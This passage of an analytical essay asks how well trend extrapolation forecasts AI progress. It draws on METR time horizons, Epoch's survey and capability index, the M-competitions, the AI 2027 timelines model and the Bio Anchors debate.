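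METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to the January median than to the March guess. With about six weeks of the year left, the horizon would reach 35 hours by December 31 if it doubled every 3.6 months, which is still inside the January range. To reach 100 hours, it would have to double every three weeks. The comparison is imperfect because Cotra was forecasting for tasks like those in the old set, on which a model might have a longer horizon than on METR's harder new ones.

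Cotra's March revision fairly clearly depended on a fast doubling time and a single imprecise measurement. Getting from 12 hours in February to 100 in December requires a doubling every 3.3 months, which is near the fast end of METR's estimates. The 12-hour starting point was also uncertain, since the top of its interval was 12 times the bottom. With a 3.6-month doubling time, 12 hours grows to 68 after nine months, while 5.3 hours, the bottom of the interval, grows to 30. In terms of exponential smoothing, Cotra gave the latest observation a very high weight when the observations had become unusually noisy.

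### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

METR's series is only one measure. Epoch AI, a research institute, worked with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest to review a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Five of the questions were about benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems.

| Benchmark | Kind of problem | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
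|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software issues | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The starting scores include results from OpenAI's o3 model where available. Some participants answered before the survey's organisers had updated the reference figures, so not all participants saw the same numbers.

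The median forecast beat the naive forecast, which repeats the last score, on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath the median missed by 0.7 percentage points and the naive forecast by 16.7. The advantage was small on SWE-bench Verified, where the median missed by 7.1 points and the naive forecast by 9.2. The medians were too low on every benchmark except SWE-bench Verified, which had the least room left below 100%.

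These results test human forecasts, not pure extrapolation. Some participants extended past rates of improvement, but others reasoned about which skills companies would train for, or whether a company would want to publish a high hacking score. Epoch suspects that the Cybench forecasts were poor partly because many participants did not extrapolate its trend. The median of several hundred answers is also a combined forecast, and combining may have made it more accurate, as it did in M1. The participants came mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were not a random sample of forecasters.

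Trend-following failed more clearly for revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given participants an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Many participants mentioned growth rates of up to threefold a year, but Epoch calculated that even threefold growth from a better starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Actual growth from that figure was about 4.8-fold.

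### An S-curve that levelled off too early

Exponential growth usually ends somewhere, and a natural alternative is an S-shaped, or logistic, curve, which rises faster and faster up to an inflection point and then flattens. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted one to the horizons of 15 leading models in METR's data:

h = γ / (1 + e^−(δ₁·d + δ₂))

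The best-fitting curve put the inflection point at June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. Its mean squared error on the AI models used to fit it was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The units are evidently minutes squared, so typical errors were about 5 minutes for the best-fitting curve and 18 minutes for METR's.

The score favours the S-curve for reasons that have little to do with forecasting. Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise squared errors in raw time. METR's line minimises squared errors in logarithms, where being 20% off counts the same for every model. In raw time, a 20% error is 35 minutes on a horizon of 173 minutes and about one minute on a horizon of 5.4 minutes. After squaring, the first error counts about a thousand times as much. The few newest models therefore nearly determine the score, and a curve that bends to pass near them scores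 better. A few series with large numbers could dominate the average squared error in M1 as well. The S-curve also has three adjustable parameters, while the exponential has two. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair and that they had no held-back data.

Later measurements exceed the plateau that the logistic curve implies. The curve levels off at γ, which is twice its height at the inflection point. If the inflection point was in June 2025, when leading models had horizons of around 100 minutes, the plateau would be roughly 3.3 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed that in METR's December 2025 data, at 4.8 hours, but its interval ran from under 2 hours to 21 and so included the plateau. For Opus 4.6, even the bottom of the interval, 5.3 hours, was above the plateau. The November figure is about eight times as high.

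METR had noted that logistic fits are hard to trust because small changes in the data can produce very different plateaus. This happens because the left side of a logistic curve looks like an exponential.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for an AI model's basic ability and one for reasoning, the step-by-step working that companies began to train for in 2024. They presented it as a plausible alternative to the exponential rather than a rigorous forecast. Their fit put the inflection in basic ability in November 2024 and the one in reasoning in June 2026. The resulting curve stayed close to METR's seven-month trend until about July 2026 and then flattened. The plateau was wrong within weeks, and by November this curve too was far too low. They also proved that a series of such curves can look exponential for as long as new ones keep arriving. They are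 still right that extending an exponential assumes new breakthroughs will replace exhausted ones, which the past trend alone cannot guarantee.

### A second trend: Epoch's combined scale

A trend in software tasks might not hold for other kinds of tasks. Epoch maintains a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. A straight line on the ECI means a steady gain in points per year, with no fixed doubling time.

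The ECI also began rising roughly twice as fast in early 2024. A forecaster who extended the earlier line would have predicted about half of the gain that followed. Epoch AI checked several measures for acceleration and found it on three, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Both fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check answers automatically. Epoch found no similar speed-up on WeirdML, a test in which models work without external tools, though it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

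The trend may then have broken a second time. METR found that Anthropic's models gained ECI points about twice as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and that month, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). A forecast made in October 2025 by extending the earlier trend would have predicted about half of Anthropic's later gain, or between a third and three-quarters of it given METR's range.

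The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, did not anticipate the change either, though it uses a more elaborate model in which AI speeds up AI research. METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that this implied progress at 1.7 times the historical pace. In August 2026, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. The 1.7 figure is itself an uncertain estimate, so this is weaker evidence of a forecasting error than a missed benchmark score would be.

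Lifland and colleagues then made new projections, including one based on the ECI. They estimated how much each additional point was speeding up software research and extended the trend to the stage at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They projected that this would happen in December 2027 if AI companies' reports of their past productivity gains were accurate, and in July 2027 if AI had contributed nothing meaningful until a year earlier.

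## Whether the competition results carry over to AI progress

No published work appears to argue in full from the M-competitions to forecasts of AI, so the argument here is a reconstruction. It has five premises:

1. Simple extrapolation forecasts about as well as more complex methods.
2. Measures of AI progress resemble the series in the competitions.
3. The simple way to forecast a growing series is to extend its recent rate of growth.
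4. The measured quantity is the one people want to know about.
5. Whatever drives the growth will go on working in the same way.

If all five hold, the best forecast of AI progress is a straight line on METR's chart. Experts have been sympathetic to that conclusion. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) reports a survey in which they placed extrapolation in the top third of forecasting methods for importance and among the three most feasible.

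### Simple and complex methods

M1 and M3 support the first premise. M4 and M5 count against it, since machine learning helped win M4 and dominated M5. But *The Complexity Router* (2026) notes that M5's winners had plentiful data, and *Evaluating State of the Art, Forecasting Ensembles- and Meta-learning Strategies* points out that the series resembled one another. Petropoulos and colleagues report that machine-learning methods that treated each M4 series separately did poorly. A neural network trained only on the 14 AI models in METR's January 2026 revision would have almost no data to learn from.

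Smyl's network gained from pooling the M4 series even though they came from many unrelated fields. A forecaster could likewise pool METR's series with the histories of other technologies, though people would disagree about which technologies are similar enough to AI.

The complex models in AI forecasting also differ from those in the contests. ARIMA still extrapolates from past data, whereas the AI Futures Project's model represents the causes of AI progress, so a tie between ARIMA and exponential smoothing is no evidence against causal models. The contests do support using few adjustable parameters when there are few data points.

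### How AI data differ from the contest data

| | M-competitions | METR's time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Number of series | 1,001 in M1, 100,000 in M4 | 1 |
| Length | As few as 13 values in M4's yearly series, at most 126 in M3 | 14 models in the January 2026 revision |
| Forecast distance | 6 years for yearly data in M1, 18 months for monthly data | 5 years in METR's first forecast |
| Typical change within a year | About 20% in 68 monthly M1 series | 3.3-fold to 8-fold |

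Length and distance are not the main problem, because METR's series is about as long as a short yearly series in M4 and M1 included forecasts six years ahead. Growth is the larger difference. The bottom right cell assumes doubling times of seven and four months, and at such speeds a modest error in the growth rate soon becomes enormous. If the true doubling time is d₁ and the forecaster assumes d₂, then after t months the forecast is off by a factor of

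2^(t/d₁ − t/d₂)

With doubling times of four months for d₁ and seven for d₂, the two extrapolations differ by a factor of about 5 after 21 months and 86 after five years. Forecast errors are much smaller for a business series whose values change by a fifth in a year.

Extrapolators can answer that people mostly want dates, and that errors in dates seem milder. Starting from one hour in February 2025, the seven-month doubling trend takes 33 months to reach METR's November 2026 figure of 27 hours, which was actually reached in 21. A one-year delay is a serious error, but it sounds less absurd than being wrong by a factor of 3.4.

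Another difference is that a competition score averages results over thousands of series, while METR has only one. Even M1's successful average of six methods beat a typical rival on only 59% of the series, so on a single series picked at random it was only somewhat more likely than the rival to be the more accurate.

A good record can also hide a method's failure to account for rare breaks. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, imagines a world with a 2% chance of a great catastrophe each year. Forecasters who say 0% will have a better record than those who say 2% until the catastrophe happens, which takes 50 years on average. The chance of getting through a decade without one is 82%. Tests over short periods therefore tend to favour methods that ignore rare breaks, and many people who forecast AI are worried about such a break.

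### What counts as extending the trend

The methods that did well in the contests rarely extended a trend at its full slope. M1's long-range winner flattened the trend, the Theta method halved its slope, and several strong M4 entries averaged flat, straight-line and damped forecasts. So the contest results do not directly support extrapolating an undamped exponential.

Taken literally, the competition results support a much worse method for this purpose. Suppose the leading horizon had risen from 30 minutes to an hour in the seven months before February 2025. Holt's method, applied to the raw hours, would add another half hour every seven months and forecast 2.5 hours for November 2026. Applied to the logarithms of the hours, it would forecast three doublings, to 8 hours. Taking logarithms matters more here than the choice between simple and complex methods, and the reason for taking them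 comes from METR's data, not from the competitions.

On the logarithmic scale, the Theta method would extend the trend at half its fitted slope. It would forecast 2.8 hours if the fitted doubling time was seven months and 6.2 hours if it was four, both far below 27 hours. In the earlier calculation, damping made the seven-month forecast worse and barely changed the size of the error in the four-month forecast. One series over 21 months is too little evidence to overturn results from thousands of series. But damping helps when trends tend to flatten, as Gardner thought they did in M1, and METR's trend got steeper.

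### Whether the measured quantity is the one that matters

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable guide to tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. For tasks AI cannot do at all, Erdil prefers to reason from their difficulty, judged by how much computing the brain uses, how much training data exists and how easily a developer can check the answers.

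Erdil's main historical example is a forecast by the economist Robin Hanson. In 2012, Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had moved towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. He assumed that progress would continue at the same pace and estimated that reaching human level would take another century or more. For example, an answer of 10% would imply another 180 years. Erdil also reproduces a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do. The table lists none of the abilities that stood out by 2025, such as programming, mathematics and answering questions about a text.

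More recently, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. He took the 20% of US tasks, weighted by wages, that language models could affect, assumed that 23% of those would be worth automating, and multiplied the resulting 4.6% by the expected productivity gain. Erdil finds this estimate reasonable for a better version of existing language models, but expects AI to learn tasks that the 20% leaves out.

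These examples are weaker evidence against METR's trend line than they look. Hanson extrapolated experts' impressions, and Acemoglu held the set of affected tasks fixed. METR's scale already includes tasks that AI cannot yet do, because people can time themselves on a month-long project before any model can finish it. This answers Erdil's objection for software, but not for robotics or office work that METR doesn't test.

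Erdil's alternative assumes that finding algorithms as good as the brain's will take somewhere between the computing already spent on AI, perhaps 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵, with every power of ten equally likely. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of those 15 powers, which gives a 20% chance, and Erdil halves it to 10% to allow for errors in the model. This approach also has a weakness, because the equal likelihoods are an assumption and nobody has a track record for estimates of this kind.

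A related objection appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superhuman AI. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* grants that steady lines often continue for another year or two, but argues that nobody knows what a given height on the line means in practice. Perplexity, for example, measures how well a model predicts text, but nobody could have worked out in advance what level of perplexity would correspond to a given level of chess skill. Time horizons are easier to interpret, which is one reason METR's chart became popular. Even so, an employer cannot infer from a one-month horizon on METR's tasks whether AI can replace a programmer for a month.

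Some critics argue that AI capability has no true scale. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 4.8 hours on METR's tasks, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of about 12. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that single update would have added more capability than the entire previous history of AI. On a logarithmic scale, the same update is only 1.3 doublings, the same size as a step from 5 minutes to 12.5. Neither scale is the correct one, so whether capability is speeding up depends partly on the choice of axis. The objection matters less for forecasts of the horizon itself, because a forecaster can predict when a model will pass 100 hours without knowing how much more capable it will be.

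### Benchmarks and real work

The most direct evidence on this premise comes from data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares these data with the time horizons implied by benchmarks. He reports that the implied horizons at 80% success were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on September 1, the benchmark estimate was 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's figure, which was therefore about 12 minutes.

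If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, real work would follow the same curve as the benchmarks with a delay of 18 months, at METR's latest pace of 3.6 months per doubling. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the benchmark trend overstates how fast the horizon for real work is growing as well as how long it is.

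Naam lists three objections from critics. The comparison converts scores on Epoch's combined scale into horizons, and that scale may not be ideal for this. Anthropic, which has released less data, may be ahead. And some of the companies' tasks may be impossible, which could matter a great deal at an 80% threshold, since no model can succeed 80% of the time if more than a fifth of the tasks have no solution. Five months of data from one company is also a short series. Still, *Forecasting AI Progress* had identified choosing an indicator as the main difficulty with extrapolation, and Naam's comparison suggests that the difficulty is large.

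### When the doubling time itself changes

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. An accompanying timelines model forecast when a company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extended METR's time horizons at 80% success, starting from 15 minutes.

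The model gave 45% weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as its predecessor, n doublings take

T · (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

With the model's median T of 4.5 months and d of 0.9, ten doublings take 29 months, compared with 45 months at a constant rate. As n grows, the total time approaches 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, so the superexponential curve reaches infinity by then. The model measures progress in computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so using calendar time is a simplification. The superexponential curve is roughly the reverse of a damped trend, and the competitions provide no evidence for it.

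In June 2025 a pseudonymous physicist, titotal, criticized the model for lacking both a strong theoretical basis and a good fit to past data. One criticism was that the date of infinity does not depend on the starting horizon, because the formula for it contains only T and d. An AI that began with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would become infinitely capable on the same day as one that began at 15 minutes. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* answers that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the pace depends on how capable the AI already is. That reply is fair, but the date still depends on two uncertain numbers. Raising d from 0.9 to 0.92, the group's later median, delays infinity by 11 months if T stays the same.

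The group's case for the curve is mainly conceptual. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon, and an exponential never reaches infinity, so growth must eventually become faster than exponential. The group also argues that long projects draw on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from one-year tasks to two-year tasks should be easier than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks. The infinity argument is sound if such an AI is possible, but it does not establish when growth becomes faster than exponential. The group puts little weight on the apparent signs of this change in the data so far.

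Correcting the mistakes that titotal and another critic found, along with some smaller improvements, moved the median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated probability of one arriving by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The AI Futures Project calls revisions of this size normal and argues that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

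The blogger dynomight, in *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*, doubts that the horizon model's mathematics added much. Dynomight argues that simulations are worth building when a system follows well-understood rules with complicated results, as the climate does. The horizon model mostly predicts how fast one quantity will rise, and its key numbers are guesses with or without a simulation. Dynomight instead drew 50 plausible futures by hand on METR's chart and counted how many had reached each level by each year. The median curve reached a one-month horizon at 80% success in early 2032, with the 10th and 90th percentiles in 2028 and 2039. This method makes its assumptions easy to see. But one person drew all 50 curves, so they are not independent forecasts and lack much of what made combining forecasts work in the contests.

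In November 2026 the AI Futures Project changed its view again, after Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report that AI had raised Anthropic's pace of progress 1.7-fold. METR had guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the doubling in that pace, and 1.7 matches 2 to the power of 0.8. Applying the same power to METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives a range of 1.2 to 2.4. A 1.7-fold increase in pace would shorten a seven-month doubling time to about four months.

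The update includes simple extrapolations of quantities such as productivity gains and the share of research tasks that AI performs. They suggest that AI will reach the stage where it could replace the best human researchers between July 2027 and mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to simulated runs that match the 1.7 figure, gives February 2027. In August, the team's most bullish member had put the chance of AI reaching that stage before 2029 at only 50%.

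If METR is right, the assumption that the underlying process stays the same is already false at one company, Anthropic. Outsiders cannot easily check METR's estimate because, according to Naam, Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence. The estimate is compatible with Naam's findings, which concern OpenAI and Google. Research could be accelerating at Anthropic while AI's everyday usefulness elsewhere grows more slowly than benchmark scores.

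### Compared with what?

The best-known attack on forecasting AI from trends is Yudkowsky's 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The essay mainly criticizes Cotra's 2020 report, known as Bio Anchors, which extended trends in computing until they reached estimates of how much computing AGI would need, and forecast that AGI would arrive around 2050.

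Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts that Yudkowsky pointed to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who used similar reasoning in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010. Moravec's projection of computing power was almost exactly right, but human-level AI did not arrive. Yudkowsky compared the method to predicting AGI from the brain's 20-watt power consumption, and expected new ways of building AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Holden Karnofsky, who then led the foundation behind the report, objected in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique addressed assumptions the report did not make.

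Five years later, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* found that the trends had mostly held and that one badly estimated number had made the forecast date wrong. Cotra had expected better algorithms to make computing about 30% more effective each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. Together with smaller errors, this meant that effective computing power grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, a 230-fold difference after five years. With the measured rates, a later version of the model gives a date of 2030. Green and Armstrong recommend splitting a hard forecast into parts, but warn that errors can multiply when the parts are multiplied together.

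One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay replied that anyone who says a forecasting method has not worked should compare it with another method. A second commenter objected that a critic can expose a real flaw without having a replacement. Both are right, because a flaw is a reason to trust a forecast less, but only a comparison can show that another method deserves more trust. The M-competitions made such comparisons routine.

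Forecasting methods can't yet be scored on AGI because the field lacks resolved forecasts, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Forecasts from the methods that rival extrapolation have also changed a lot. The median date in surveys of AI researchers went from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023. The median on the forecasting website Metaculus fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 by early 2026. The definitions of AGI differ, but if it arrives in the 2030s, Cotra's extrapolation, which Yudkowsky attacked, will have been closer than the 2020 Metaculus median, which was about 20 years later than hers.
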